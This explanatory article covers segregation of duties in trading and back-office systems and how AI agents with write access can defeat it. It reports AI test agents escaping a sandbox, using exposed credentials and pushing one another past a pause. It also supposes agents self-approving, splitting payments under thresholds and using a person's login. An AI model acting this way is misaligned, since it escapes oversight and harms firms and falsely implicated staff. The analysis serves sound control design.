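# Segregation of duties when AI agents hold write access in trading and back-office systems

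## What segregation of duties is and what it takes for granted

Segregation of duties means dividing a sensitive process so that no party can complete it alone. In a financial firm, the person who requests a payment, a trade, an accounting entry or a change to a computer system does not also approve it and carry it out. This makes fraud harder, because a thief needs a partner, and it catches honest mistakes, because a second person checks the work before it takes effect. Banks, brokers and fund managers build whole departments around the practice, and their auditors test for it. It developed among human employees, but some of their work is now passing to AI agents, which are programs that can prepare orders, start payments and update records on their own.

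### One trade, three offices

Suppose a fund manager buys 10,000 shares at £20 each, for a total of £200,000. In the front office, the part of the firm that deals with clients and markets, a portfolio manager chooses the shares and a trader sends the order to a broker, who buys them on an exchange. The middle office checks the trade against the fund's limits, values the new position and measures the risk it adds. The back office then confirms the price, quantity and date with the broker, and instructs the custodian, the bank that holds the fund's cash and securities, to pay £200,000 and receive the shares. This exchange, called settlement, usually happens one or two business days after the trade.

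The accountants, meanwhile, enter the trade in the books. On the day of the trade they add £200,000 to the fund's investments and the same sum to what it owes the broker; at settlement they cancel the debt and reduce the cash. The last step is reconciliation, which means comparing the firm's records with independent records, here the custodian's statement, and explaining any differences. If the ledger shows 10,000 shares and the custodian reports 9,000, either a delivery has failed or somebody has made a wrong entry or taken 1,000 shares.

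Firms divide work among these offices differently, and small firms often have no middle office. The Association of Corporate Treasurers, a professional body for people who manage companies' cash, acknowledges that no two companies are organised alike but still treats having different staff in each office as a fundamental control.

Accountants divide the same work differently, into four functions that they keep separate: authorising a transaction, holding the asset, recording the transaction, and reconciling the record. This division applies to a shop till as well as to a trading floor. Each combination of functions makes a particular fraud possible. Someone who authorises purchases and also controls the cash can pay a supplier who does not exist. Someone who holds securities and keeps the ledger can sell a few and write them off. A bookkeeper who also reconciles the record can explain away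 the difference that would have exposed a false entry. In the share purchase, the portfolio manager authorises, the custodian holds, an accountant records, and a different employee reconciles. Comparing the custodian's statement with the ledger is useful because nobody inside the firm can edit the statement.

### Maker-checker and changes to systems

For single transactions, the usual form of segregation of duties is maker-checker, in which one person enters a transaction and another reviews it. For example, a clerk (the maker) enters a £48,000 payment to a supplier, and the system stores it as pending. A colleague (the checker) compares the payee, account number and amount with the invoice, then releases or rejects the payment. The system blocks the release if the maker and checker have the same login.

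Firms accept the extra work of a second check because it lets fewer wrong payments through. If the clerk gets one payment in 200 wrong and the checker misses one wrong payment in ten, then one payment in 2,000 goes out wrong. This calculation holds only if the checker's misses are independent of the clerk's errors. When both read the account number off the same forged invoice, the second check adds almost no protection.

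*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much authority AI agents actually hold, illustrates the same arrangement with three imaginary banks. In the first, a case handler has no access to payments, so the bank cannot compensate a wronged client. In the second, the case handler can make a payment alone. In the third, the case handler can only request a payment and a payment reviewer can only approve one, so money moves only when both take part. The third bank can do everything the second can, but it needs two parties to do it.

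A change to a computer system involves three roles. The requestor proposes the change, the approver must consent before it can happen, and the deployer puts it into effect. For example, a programmer might propose a new version of the software that calculates management fees, a colleague reviews and approves it, and a release engineer installs it on the live system. The same roles apply to payments and accounting entries. The maker is the requestor, the checker is the approver, and the deployer is the person or, very often, the program that sends the payment or posts the entry.

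Financial controls should cover system changes. A payment system can enforce maker-checker only if nobody can change the system unnoticed. An employee with unrestricted access to its live code, or to the table that holds suppliers' bank details, can redirect money without entering a payment. System changes can also cause damage by accident, as when a faulty software release in 2012 brought down the broker Knight Capital.

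### The versions from computer security

Computer scientists have their own version of the idea. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight principles for designing secure systems, including one they called separation of privilege. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one, because different people can hold the keys. Once the keys are separated, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples were a bank safe-deposit box and a weapons system that fires a nuclear missile only when two people each give the correct command.

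This principle depends on two other principles from Saltzer and Schroeder. Least privilege gives every program and user only the access the job needs, and complete mediation has the system check every access to every object. Without them, a program or user could bypass the two-key requirement by another route. They allowed the keys to be held by separate programs, organisations or individuals, so the principle does not in itself require a human.

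The version closest to accounting came in 1987, when David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney published *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*. They observed that businesses worry more about who can alter their books than about who can read their secrets, which is the main concern in military security. Their model has two parts. The first is the well-formed transaction, which means that users can change important data only through programs that somebody has certified to take the books from one valid state to another. An example is a program that posts both sides of a double entry and cannot post just one.

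The second part is separation of duty. The system keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and set of data items, and it runs a program only if the combination is on the list. Someone must certify that the list as a whole keeps incompatible duties apart. A person who can certify a program, or change the list for it, may not run it. This rule applies to the employee from the previous section who rewrites the payment system.

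Clark and Wilson's reason for this is that a computer can check whether its records agree with each other, but not whether they match what is in the warehouse. So a firm splits a purchase into steps (authorising the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, authorising the payment) and gives each step to a different person. If the goods never came, the person at the loading bay has no reason to record that they did, and the records fail to match. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* documents a workshop that professional and government bodies held that October in response to the paper.

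A firm can enforce the separation statically or dynamically. Under static separation, a login with the right to enter payments never has the right to approve them. An auditor can verify this from the list of permissions, without looking at any payments. Dynamic separation lets one login hold both rights but blocks their use on the same item. Amira may enter one payment and approve another that Ben entered, but the system stops her from approving her own. This suits small teams. In a department of four with static separation, two makers and two checkers, payments stop when both checkers are ill, whereas under the dynamic rule any two people can keep processing payments. However, dynamic separation requires the system to record who took each step of each payment and check that record before allowing an approval.

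Dynamic rules fitted badly with the official security standards of the time. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, described a dynamic rule in real commercial use that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's criteria for secure computers could not enforce on their own. They also examined a product that many firms used to protect financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duty, but it met neither the government criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

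### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed on 26 February 1995. The British government published the official inquiry's report, the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), that July. Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented its findings to Parliament in a statement recorded in Hansard (1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) summarises the findings for regulators.

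Nick Leeson joined the bank's Singapore subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore, in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was authorised to arbitrage futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. This meant buying on one of the Singapore and Osaka exchanges and selling on the other to profit from small price differences. Barings regarded this as low-risk because the two sides offset each other. But Leeson spent two and a half years making one-sided bets on Japanese shares and bonds, and put the losses in secret accounts. By the end of 1993 the hidden loss exceeded £20 million. A year later it exceeded £200 million, while the draft accounts showed a profit of £102 million. By 27 February 1995 it was £827 million, against recorded group capital of about £350 million.

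He could hide the losses because he ran both the dealing desk and the back office. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, this let him manipulate the number and details of his own transactions after making them. The Institute of Internal Auditors Australia adds that it let him falsify reports and get around regulatory and compliance requirements. He could both make a trade and decide how the books recorded it, two functions that accountants keep separate.

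In 1994, Barings' internal auditors warned of an "excessive concentration of powers" (Los Angeles Times, 1995) and recommended that Leeson give up the back office, but nobody made him do so. The reasons reported since are ordinary. According to Zawya (2006), the bank thought a separate back-office manager was too expensive. The Independent reported that the auditors had noted a shortage of experienced back-office staff and worried that a competitor might hire Leeson away. *I should have stopped Leeson, admits Barings director*, also in The Independent, reports that his regional superior, Simon Jones, later blamed an order from the chief executive to concentrate on another office's problems.

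People usually cite Barings for the missing separation of duties in Singapore, but there was a separation between Singapore and London. Leeson could request money to cover his losses, but most of it had to come from London, so the requestor and approver were different people. London sent it without checking what it was for. According to Hansard, Clarke told the House that the bank advanced the funds with "no independent check on the validity of the requests" and no attempt to match them to any known trading position. Managers generally believed that they were lending to clients, but they did not ask why the loans came to more than £300 million when the clients had put up only about £31 million in collateral. The credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Just before the bank collapsed, the funding had reached twice the group's capital.

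London had no independent information to check Singapore's requests for money against, because Leeson controlled the information that supported them. An early draft of the 1994 audit proposed reconciling the money sent to Singapore with the exchange's demands for cash, but Leeson objected that this was unnecessary and cumbersome, a senior manager took his side, and the auditors dropped it. The inquiry's lessons for management rightly stated that "clear segregation of duties is fundamental to any effective control system", but a second party who signs whatever arrives provides very little of the protection that segregation is meant to give.

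### AI agents, write access and service accounts

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its steps and software tools to carry them out. The model receives a goal and a description of the available tools, then requests the use of one, such as a ledger search. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model chooses the next step. This repeats until the model determines that the task is finished. Unlike a conventional payment program, which follows steps a programmer set in advance, an agent chooses its steps as it runs and may choose different ones from one run to the next.

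Write access is permission to change a system's records or settings, or to send instructions from it. An agent with read access can compare the ledger with the custodian's statement and list the differences for an accountant. With write access, it can also post the correcting entries itself. Even with only read access, the agent can affect the books, because an accountant may simply copy its list into them. *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) therefore counts an agent's output as economically consequential whenever it can influence assets, limits, prices, approvals or accounting entries.

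Programs usually log in through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a named person. Banks had thousands of these long before language models, for jobs such as sending the night's payment file. Because such a program does the same thing every night, banks could more easily tolerate permissions wider than the job needed. For agents, Gong and colleagues want each running copy to have its own registered identity and a named person who stays responsible for it, because they believe accountability does not transfer to software.

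### What the design assumes

Segregation of duties depends on several assumptions about the parties it separates. Few procedure manuals list these assumptions, because they are close enough to true for human staff.

Segregation of duties assumes that each login belongs to one person. A payment system stops a maker from approving her own work by comparing two logins, without checking who is using them. Saltzer and Schroeder already distinguished the login from the person. Their glossary defines a "principal", the entity that receives permissions, as the unit of accountability in a computer system, and has a separate entry for a principal that several individuals may use. Shared passwords and spare administrator accounts have always weakened the link between login and person. Firms repair it by tying logins to named employees, but this works poorly when one AI agent can use several service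 accounts.

Segregation of duties assumes that collusion is costly and risky. A clerk who wants help with a theft has to approach a colleague, who may refuse, report the approach, or demand half the money and later reveal the theft. Clark and Wilson acknowledged that separation of duty fails when employees conspire, and they suggested choosing at random who performs a step so that a conspirator cannot know in advance whom to recruit. This reasoning assumes that the parties have separate interests and must take a risk to cooperate, but two copies of one model may go wrong in the same way without any agreement.

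Segregation of duties also assumes that errors build up slowly enough for later checks to catch them. Much of its protection comes from daily reconciliations, monthly reviews and yearly audits, so the possible damage is roughly the rate of bad actions multiplied by the time until somebody notices. A clerk who enters 40 payments a day can get at most 40 wrong before the next morning's reconciliation, while a program that sends ten a second could send 288,000 in an eight-hour day. The losses at Barings had already strained this assumption. The Independent reported that inspectors in Singapore concluded timely action could probably have averted the collapse until February 1995, which gave the bank more than two years to discover the problem. But futures let the losses grow quickly at the end, and a quarter of the eventual gross losses came on a single day.

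The last assumption is that the approver has independent judgement and something to lose. Judgement here means being able to doubt a request and to test it against evidence that the requestor does not control. The risk of losing a job or professional reputation, or sometimes of being prosecuted, gives the approver a reason to check requests even when busy. Barings' managers in London had a lot to lose, and by July 1995, as far as Clarke knew, everyone responsible in the bank's management had left. They had still approved the transfers without looking, so having something to lose does not guarantee scrutiny even from people, and an AI approver has no job or reputation to lose.

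## How an AI agent with write access undoes the separation

How badly those assumptions fail depends on what firms let their agents do. It is often unclear from public announcements whether an agent can change records or only read them.

### What agents at financial firms may do in late 2026

Goldman Sachs illustrates the difficulty. Early in 2026 the bank laid out plans to use Anthropic's Claude model for trade accounting and client onboarding, according to American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*. Its chief information officer, Marco Argenti, said that Anthropic's engineers had spent six months inside Goldman's technology teams helping to build the agents. The headline of PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Lets AI Agents Do Accounting and Compliance Work* describes a deployment, but the article describes tests on reconciliation, trade accounting and client vetting.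 AI News' *Goldman Sachs tests autonomous AI agents for process heavy work* adds that human oversight remains and that the bank has not shared performance figures. An agent in such a test may need only read access if an accountant posts the entries it drafts.

Surveys also leave unclear how many banks give AI agents write access. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* reported early in 2026 that 18% of banking leaders in one survey said their bank was "actively deploying" agentic AI, and another 33% said it was running pilots. SoundHound AI, which sells AI agents, commissioned the survey, and "deploying" could mean using a customer-service assistant that has no access to the ledger. In American Banker's *How banks are laying the foundation for agentic AI*, from November 2025, Ravi Khokar of the consultancy Capgemini gave a lower figure for firms with critical work running on AI, "less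 than 10% or so".

Several people who follow banking closely doubt the larger claims about AI agents. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) advise treating claims of adoption with some scepticism, because the industry has no clear definition of agentic AI and no way to measure what it earns. In *Agentic risk management could arrive ‘sooner than we think’*, Lipsky (2026) reports that the models are capable enough but that banks lack the platforms and governance to run agents safely. Wong (2026), in *Can AI beat exceptions out of the back office?*, thinks agents can help the back office with exceptions, the transactions that fail to match or settle, once firms have fixed their own internal problems.

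Evident's *Why agentic is so hard*, in circulation by December 2025, gives some reasons for banks' caution. It found that even banks that had launched agentic tools, such as BNY and Capital One, kept humans in the loop "at every turn". One executive said the bank's risk team was already busy stopping employees from letting AI too close to clients' money. Another said that the more complex an agent's task, the harder it is to find where it went wrong, which would be awkward to explain to a regulator.

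The sceptics seem right about the banks. None of these accounts describes a large bank that lets an agent post entries or release payments without a person's consent. The clearest public examples of write access come from retail brokers, whose customers can connect their own agents to live accounts. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that Robinhood opened share trading to customers' agents in May 2026 and later extended this to options for all its US customers. The back-office examples below are therefore invented, but the example of a broker's order check is real.

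### The Hugging Face incident and the banks' response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said that month that the models had been pursuing the narrow goal of getting the answers to the test, and that it had relaxed some of their safeguards to measure what they could do.

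OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gave a fuller account in August. OpenAI had meant these agents to work independently, but they used a shared piece of company software as a message board to pass on what they found and divide up the work. They used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The log of the attack described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) contains more than 17,000 events.

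The incident did not affect financial firms directly, but Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, presented it as a warning to banks that are deploying agents. The comparison is limited because OpenAI had asked these models to hack, and the one chiefly responsible was a research model that the company never planned to release. A bank's payments agent would have a more routine task and more safeguards. The incident is evidence of what capable agents can do when a control keeps them from finishing a task, but it can't be used to estimate how often a bank's agent would try to bypass one.

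Several large and mid-sized US banks have nonetheless tightened controls on agents they built themselves, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026), published in November. Four sources told the agency that banks are limiting what these agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks are restricting agents' credentials and bringing agents into the programmes that already manage employees' logins. One said banks are limiting how long an agent can keep working, keeping passwords and records out of its reach, and making backup plans in case they have to shut it down. One also said the incident had discouraged banks from adopting the newest models.

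Nearly all of these measures limit the damage an agent can do by restricting what it can reach, but they do not guarantee that a second party approves its actions. An agent that can reach only the supplier-payments system can still both request a payment and approve it.

### One agent holds two roles

Suppose the fund from the earlier example has 10,000 shares in its ledger and the custodian's statement shows 9,000, because the broker has failed to deliver the rest. The firm uses an agent to clear such differences, and the agent has read access to the statement and write access to the ledger. It finds no sale that would explain the gap, so it posts an adjustment writing off 1,000 shares. The two records now agree, the difference drops off the next morning's list, and nobody chases the broker for shares worth £20,000.

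The agent has both recorded the entries and reconciled them, which accountants don't allow a bookkeeper to do. Firms can easily end up with this arrangement because an agent saves the most labour when it handles a whole process. They may also fail to notice it. If the agent reads statements through one service account and posts entries through another, a list of permissions shows two logins, each with one right that is harmless on its own. Measuring separation therefore requires checking what an agent can do with all its logins together.

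Having the agent prepare an entry and then check it can catch arithmetic slips, but the agent brings the same misunderstanding of the task to the check, and only its instructions require it to check at all. Wang and Saxena score trading agents partly on how their safeguards are enforced, and give full marks only when something outside the model enforces them. They reason that an attacker who can insert text into what a model reads, such as an invoice or a news story, is putting it in the same input as the instructions.

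### An agent uses a person's login

A payments agent uses its own service account to enter a £48,000 payment to a supplier. A second party must approve the payment, and Ben is one of the approvers. Ben has also asked the agent to help with his morning's tasks, so it is running in his browser, where he is logged in to the payment system. The agent finds the payment among the pending items and approves it under Ben's login. The system checks that the two logins differ and sends the money.

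The damage goes beyond the one payment, because the record is now false. An auditor who reads it a year later will find Ben's name next to an approval he never gave, and if the payment was fraudulent, the firm will investigate Ben first.

Banks already face this problem on customer accounts. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that unvetted AI agents were getting into US bank accounts, and that banks including JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were rushing to contain the risk. Daly (2026) explains in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that those four and Citigroup have restricted or blocked outside agents because they struggle to tell what the customer authorised from what a rogue agent did. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, told Daly that the banks are right to do so until agents carry verifiable credentials.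 Such a credential would identify the person behind the agent and the limits that person had set.

A bank is better placed with its own internal systems, because it issues all the logins and can give each agent its own. It must also keep each agent away from everyone else's logins. The agents in the July incident looked for other people's credentials once their own access proved too narrow, so the banks' decision to move passwords out of reach seems sensible.

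### Two agents approve each other's requests

Suppose one agent prepares supplier payments and another prepares ledger corrections, and the firm has each check the other's work to save staff time. Dynamic separation allows this because neither agent approves its own requests. The payments agent misreads an invoice and pays a supplier twice, with the ledger agent's approval. The ledger agent then finds that the supplier's account does not balance and proposes booking the second payment as an extra expense. The payments agent approves the entry, so the books balance and both mistakes have valid approvals.

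Two AI agents can approve each other's work without properly checking it, even without the laziness or corruption that this would imply in two clerks. Each agent has tasks to finish and needs the other's approval to finish them.

The July incident includes a similar case. An agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised and paused. A second agent then wrote GO on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to give permission, and OpenAI's review found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals that came from other agents. A payment system that required approval from a second login could have recorded one from the second agent. Even a checker that examines each request properly may make the same errors as the requestor if both run on the same model.

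### One person directs both agents

Amira runs payment operations and maintains the instructions for the approving agent. Last month she added a line telling it to treat invoices from a supplier called Northfield as already verified. She now tells the requesting agent to pay Northfield £48,000. The approving agent compares the amount with the invoice, finds Northfield on its verified list and approves the payment. If Northfield belongs to Amira's brother, she has stolen the money without help from another employee.

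Because the firm has left one person in charge of both agents, it would not help if they ran on models from different companies, under different service accounts, and shared no errors. Clark and Wilson's 1987 rule that whoever can certify a program may not run it covers this case if firms count an agent's written instructions as part of the program. They should also count the data that the agent relies on, because Amira could have got the same result by editing the table of approved suppliers instead of the instructions.

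### The agent can call the approval itself

When a firm connects an agent to a payment system, its programmers turn the system's functions into tools that the agent can use. A programmer in a hurry may convert all of them, including the one that approves pending payments. Suppose the agent is trying to get an invoice paid by a deadline. It enters the payment, receives a message that the payment is awaiting approval, and uses the approval tool. If the payment system enforces maker-checker by comparing the login that entered the payment with the one approving it, it will reject the approval. If that comparison happens only in the screen that human approvers use, the payment will go out because the agent bypasses that screen.

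The US broker tastytrade publishes software with a more careful version of this design. Its *MCP Server* describes how a customer's AI agent can use the broker's systems through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. Of the software's 84 tools, 70 can only read. The five that submit or change an order require a confirmation token, a single-use code the agent gets from a dry run, in which the software checks the order without sending it. The token lasts 60 seconds and is tied to a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes, so an agent cannot test an order for one share and then use the same token to submit an order for a thousand.

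To buy 100 shares, an agent requests a dry run, receives the token, and submits the order with the token attached a second or two later. The software confirms that the fingerprints match and sends the order to the market. Tastytrade rightly points out that the agent cannot skip this check, but the agent can pass it without anyone's help. Wang and Saxena conclude that the token shows only that two calls by one agent are consistent. They write that it stops a careless agent but not one steered by an attacker. They also found that 17 of the 26 options-trading systems they examined can execute trades with no mandatory human step.

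The token still prevents a costly mistake, in which an agent checks one order and sends another, and tastytrade presents it as a guard against such errors. The software also has limits that the agent cannot override by approving an order itself, including a default ceiling of $50,000 on an order's effect on the account's buying power. But a customer could easily mistake the token for an approval. The *Agent Quickstart*, tastytrade's guide for AI agents, states that trading with real money "requires explicit human approval", but the token does not enforce this. The software connects to real accounts by default, and the broker's terms allow unattended trading at the customer's own risk. Whether a person ever sees the order depends on how the customer has set up the agent.

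### One large action becomes many small ones

A firm requires a person to approve any payment above $10,000. It owes a supplier $96,000, the payment is due today, and the approver has gone home. The agent sends ten payments of $9,600, each of which satisfies the rule.

A human buyer who did this would know it was an evasion. An agent might do it through ordinary problem-solving, since splitting a failing task into smaller ones that succeed is often the right thing to do. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident rarely gave up, even on tasks that looked impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods as they put in more effort. The consultancy Deloitte lists a similar risk for agents in banking, in which a payment-routing agent gets around its limits and sends funds to the wrong place.

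A cap on the daily total for each supplier would catch the ten payments, but not a payment split across several days or across several suppliers with the same owner. Steps that a firm permits individually can also add up to a forbidden result when no threshold is involved. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure IT systems, told Daly that control tests examine individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With agents, he said, auditors must also test the whole sequence, including paths that nobody expected.

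### What speed does to the loss

Agents also work much faster than clerks, and a short formula gives the effect on losses:

expected loss = actions per hour × share wrong × average loss × hours until stopped

Suppose 0.5% of actions are wrong, each wrong action costs $10,000, and the firm takes four hours to notice and stop them. A clerk who takes 20 actions an hour makes one mistake every ten hours on average, so the expected loss over those four hours is $4,000. An agent with the same error rate that takes 1,200 actions an hour makes six mistakes an hour on average, which costs the firm $240,000 over the same period.

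The expected loss per action is $50 for both the agent and the clerk, and the agent's total is higher because it does 60 times as much work. If the firm has only 80 payments to make that day, each has an expected loss of $4,000. Speed is therefore most dangerous where nothing outside the agent limits the number of actions, as when it retries a payment that has already gone through or keeps placing orders. But even with 80 payments, speed takes away the chance to intervene. The agent finishes in four minutes. A supervisor who checks on the clerk after an hour finds 20 payments made, with an expected loss of $1,000, and can stop the other 60.

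The average also doesn't show when the errors occur. A tired clerk's errors are scattered through the week, but an agent that misreads a date format may misread it every time. An error rate of 0.5% could therefore mean 199 days without errors and one day on which everything is wrong. The expected loss is still $240,000 per four-hour session, but it comes as a single loss of $48 million.

The firm could bring the agent's expected loss back down to the clerk's $4,000 by making the agent 60 times more accurate, with one error in 12,000 actions, or by stopping it within four minutes. Four minutes is a hard target for human supervisors to meet. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert on 19 July, nine days after an agent had found and shared the Hugging Face credentials. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of the unauthorised messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the first security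 response in early July did not know how significant the messages were.

The agent's speed also weakens the approval step. Someone who spends two minutes checking each payment can check 30 an hour, so checking the agent's 1,200 payments an hour would take 40 people. A single approver would have three seconds for each. A firm in this position will be tempted to let a second agent approve the payments or to raise the threshold for human review.

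### Which failures are new

An auditor from the 1990s would recognize most of these failures. Leeson held two roles at Barings. Employees have always lent each other passwords, managers have pressured both the maker and the checker, and buyers have split invoices to stay under a limit. The effort involved or the risk of being caught used to keep these practices fairly rare. At 20 actions an hour, a clerk who splits a payment into ten spends half an hour entering them, during which a colleague may ask about it, while an agent can finish in 30 seconds. A manager who pressures two subordinates risks being reported by one of them, a risk that disappears if the manager instead writes the instructions for two agents. The familiar remedies still apply to these older failures if the firm uses them on whoever controls the logins, rather than only comparing one login with another.

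AI agents create a new way for segregation of duties to fail, because two agents can approve each other's bad requests without colluding. The risk of recruiting a partner deters a dishonest clerk, but agents don't face that risk, and adding a third agent to the chain does not restore the deterrent.

An agent that can call the approval function itself poses a partly new problem. A clerk who finds the manager's signature stamp in an unlocked drawer can also approve their own work, but the clerk knows whose stamp it is, and the firm never meant to hand it over. With an agent, the firm's own programmers supply the approval function as a tool, and the agent may have no way to tell that it was meant for someone else. Approval has to come through a channel that the agent cannot operate, because the agent could also complete any extra approval steps of the same kind.

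## Working out who can bring about each change alone

An ordinary review of permissions would miss most of these failures, because each login looks harmless on its own. A firm that wants to repair its separation of duties should therefore start by listing the outcomes that could cost it money or falsify its books, and then identify every person, agent or group able to bring each one about.

### Listing the outcomes and the parties

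The fund manager from the earlier examples might start with five outcomes:

- A supplier has new bank details, so future payments go to a different account.
- A payment has left the firm.
- A trader has a higher trading limit.
- The ledger contains a new adjusting entry.
- The live system values the fund's holdings with changed pricing software.

This list contains outcomes rather than steps. It would include sending a payment but not approving one, because the firm loses money when the payment goes out. Chen and colleagues' AuthorityLens study, which supplied the three imaginary banks, defines outcomes for software in the same way. It counts a deployment only if the running application changes, so editing the stored code is not enough.

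Their definitions also hold the starting conditions fixed, including existing permissions. Only a new decision counts, so someone who gave an approval last month is not a party to today's outcome. If the firm has pre-approved any payment of up to £50,000 to a supplier, an agent that sends that supplier £48,000 is acting alone.

The list of parties must include programs as well as staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) repeats the advice to give each agent its own identity and a named owner, and warns against running agents on shared service accounts or on a person's own login. The list should group logins by the person or program that can use them, so that an agent with several service accounts appears once.

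### Why a table of conflicting roles misses agents

Firms usually look for conflicts with a table. *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* (Ferroni, 2022) explains the method using a purchasing process. The analyst lists the actors and their activities, and labels each activity as authorisation, recording, custody or verification. The activities form both the rows and the columns of the table, and a formula marks every cell where the two activities have different labels. An actor who performs two such activities on the same asset has a conflict.

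In Ferroni's example, the purchasing department authorises purchase requests and records orders. He accepts this combination because a request and an order are different assets. But the department also sends the orders to suppliers without anyone else seeing them, so he suggests that the requestor sign each order first.

This works for staff who follow a written process, although Ferroni concedes that in real firms the tables become large, error-prone and hard to maintain. Agents add a more basic problem because the table lists only the activities in the process description, and an agent may reach the same outcome by a route the description leaves out. For example, the description might have a clerk enter new bank details and a supervisor approve them, but omit the overnight import job that writes to the same supplier records. The omission matters little while no clerk can use the import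 job, but an agent may well have its login.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes permission from authority, which the table merges. A permission allows one specific operation, while authority covers all the resources a party may reach and the effects it may produce. Two paths to the same goal can use different permissions, and an agent may take either. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover both what an agent did during the test and the unauthorised effects that remain possible. For example, an agent may be able to change a supplier's bank details even if it has never done so.

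In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) distinguish permissions, which name interfaces, from authority, which describes consequences. For example, permission to use a mail tool does not specify which mail the agent sends. They add that limiting individual agents does not limit the task as a whole, since two agents that may each make one purchase can together make two.

The audit firm BDO finds similar gaps where no agents are involved. Its *Modernizing Segregation of Duties* says that a review of one application can miss a user who influences several stages of a process through different systems. Someone who can change an approval path, alter a tolerance setting or build a bot can create the same weakness as someone with two conflicting roles.

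Computer scientists had already identified a flaw in the rules behind such tables. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri point out in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty* that a rule against holding two roles is a means of making a task need at least two people. The rule fails if somebody creates one role with all the necessary permissions. It can also fail when a person's permissions change. In their example, Bob orders some goods, loses the permission to order, and then receives the permission to authorise payments. He can now pay for his own order, although he never held both permissions at once.

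Li and colleagues proved that checking whether a set of these rules achieves the aim is coNP-complete. No known method is therefore fast in every large case, although standard solvers often work in practice. Checking whether any single party currently holds all the permissions for a task is much easier, because the firm can go through the parties one by one. The firm has to repeat this check whenever somebody changes a permission. It also has to look at unfinished tasks, or it will miss cases like Bob's.

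### Smallest sufficient groups

AuthorityLens starts from an outcome and works back to the parties who can bring it about. A group is sufficient if its members can bring about the outcome under the system's rules without anyone else. It is a smallest sufficient group if removing any member would make it insufficient. If a clerk and a supervisor can send a payment together but neither can do it alone, they form a smallest sufficient group, while the same two people plus a trainee do not. The same payment can have several such groups, since an agent might also be able to send it alone.

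Two measures of the whole system follow from these groups:

share of outcomes realised = outcomes with at least one sufficient group ÷ all outcomes on the list

average parties required = sum, over the realised outcomes, of the fewest parties that suffice ÷ number of realised outcomes

If compensating the wronged client is the only outcome on the list, the one of the three imaginary banks that cannot pay the client has a share of zero and an undefined average. The other two both have a share of 100%, but the average is one at the bank where the case handler can pay alone and two at the bank where a reviewer must approve.

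The calculation covers every state that the system's settings allow, however rare. If a payment system lets one operator release payments during an outage, a payment counts as needing only one party all year, even when there is no outage. The rule is this strict because a thief needs only one route and can wait until it is available.

Chen and colleagues also score each party. For each outcome, they find the smallest group in which the party is necessary and divide one by the size of that group. A party scores 1 if it can act alone, 1/2 if it needs one other party, and 0 if it cannot contribute. They then average the party's scores over the list of outcomes.

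Suppose a payments agent can release money alone, and the firm adds a second agent with the same access. Both agents score 1 because either can send the money, and Chen and colleagues call this authority replication. If the payment system instead requires both agents to consent, each scores 1/2, which they call authority separation. A diagram would show two agents in either case, but replication adds another party that can lose the firm's money without adding a check.

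### What the measures found in coding agents

Chen and colleagues applied the measures to three agents that write and run software: OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenCode. They tested 13 configurations against the same list of 599 outcomes, which included reading private files, granting access, changing business records and deploying software. They inspected the source code and carried out the operations in controlled environments with made-up data and credentials. The table shows some of the results.

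| Configuration | One party suffices | Two needed | Three needed | Not possible | Average required |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Codex, user approval | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI, Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.86 |
| Gemini CLI, Default with model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.84 |
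| Gemini CLI, Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.01 |
| Gemini CLI, Yolo with model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.99 |
| Gemini CLI, Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.09 |

Switching Codex to Full Access adds only two outcomes to those it can help bring about, but it raises the share that the assistant can bring about alone from 53% to 100%. The main effect of the setting is to remove the need for the user's approval. With user approval on, the assistant's score is (318 + 279/2) ÷ 599, or 0.764, and under Full Access it is 1. Codex can also replicate by starting further assistants with the same permissions, each of which has the same score as the original.

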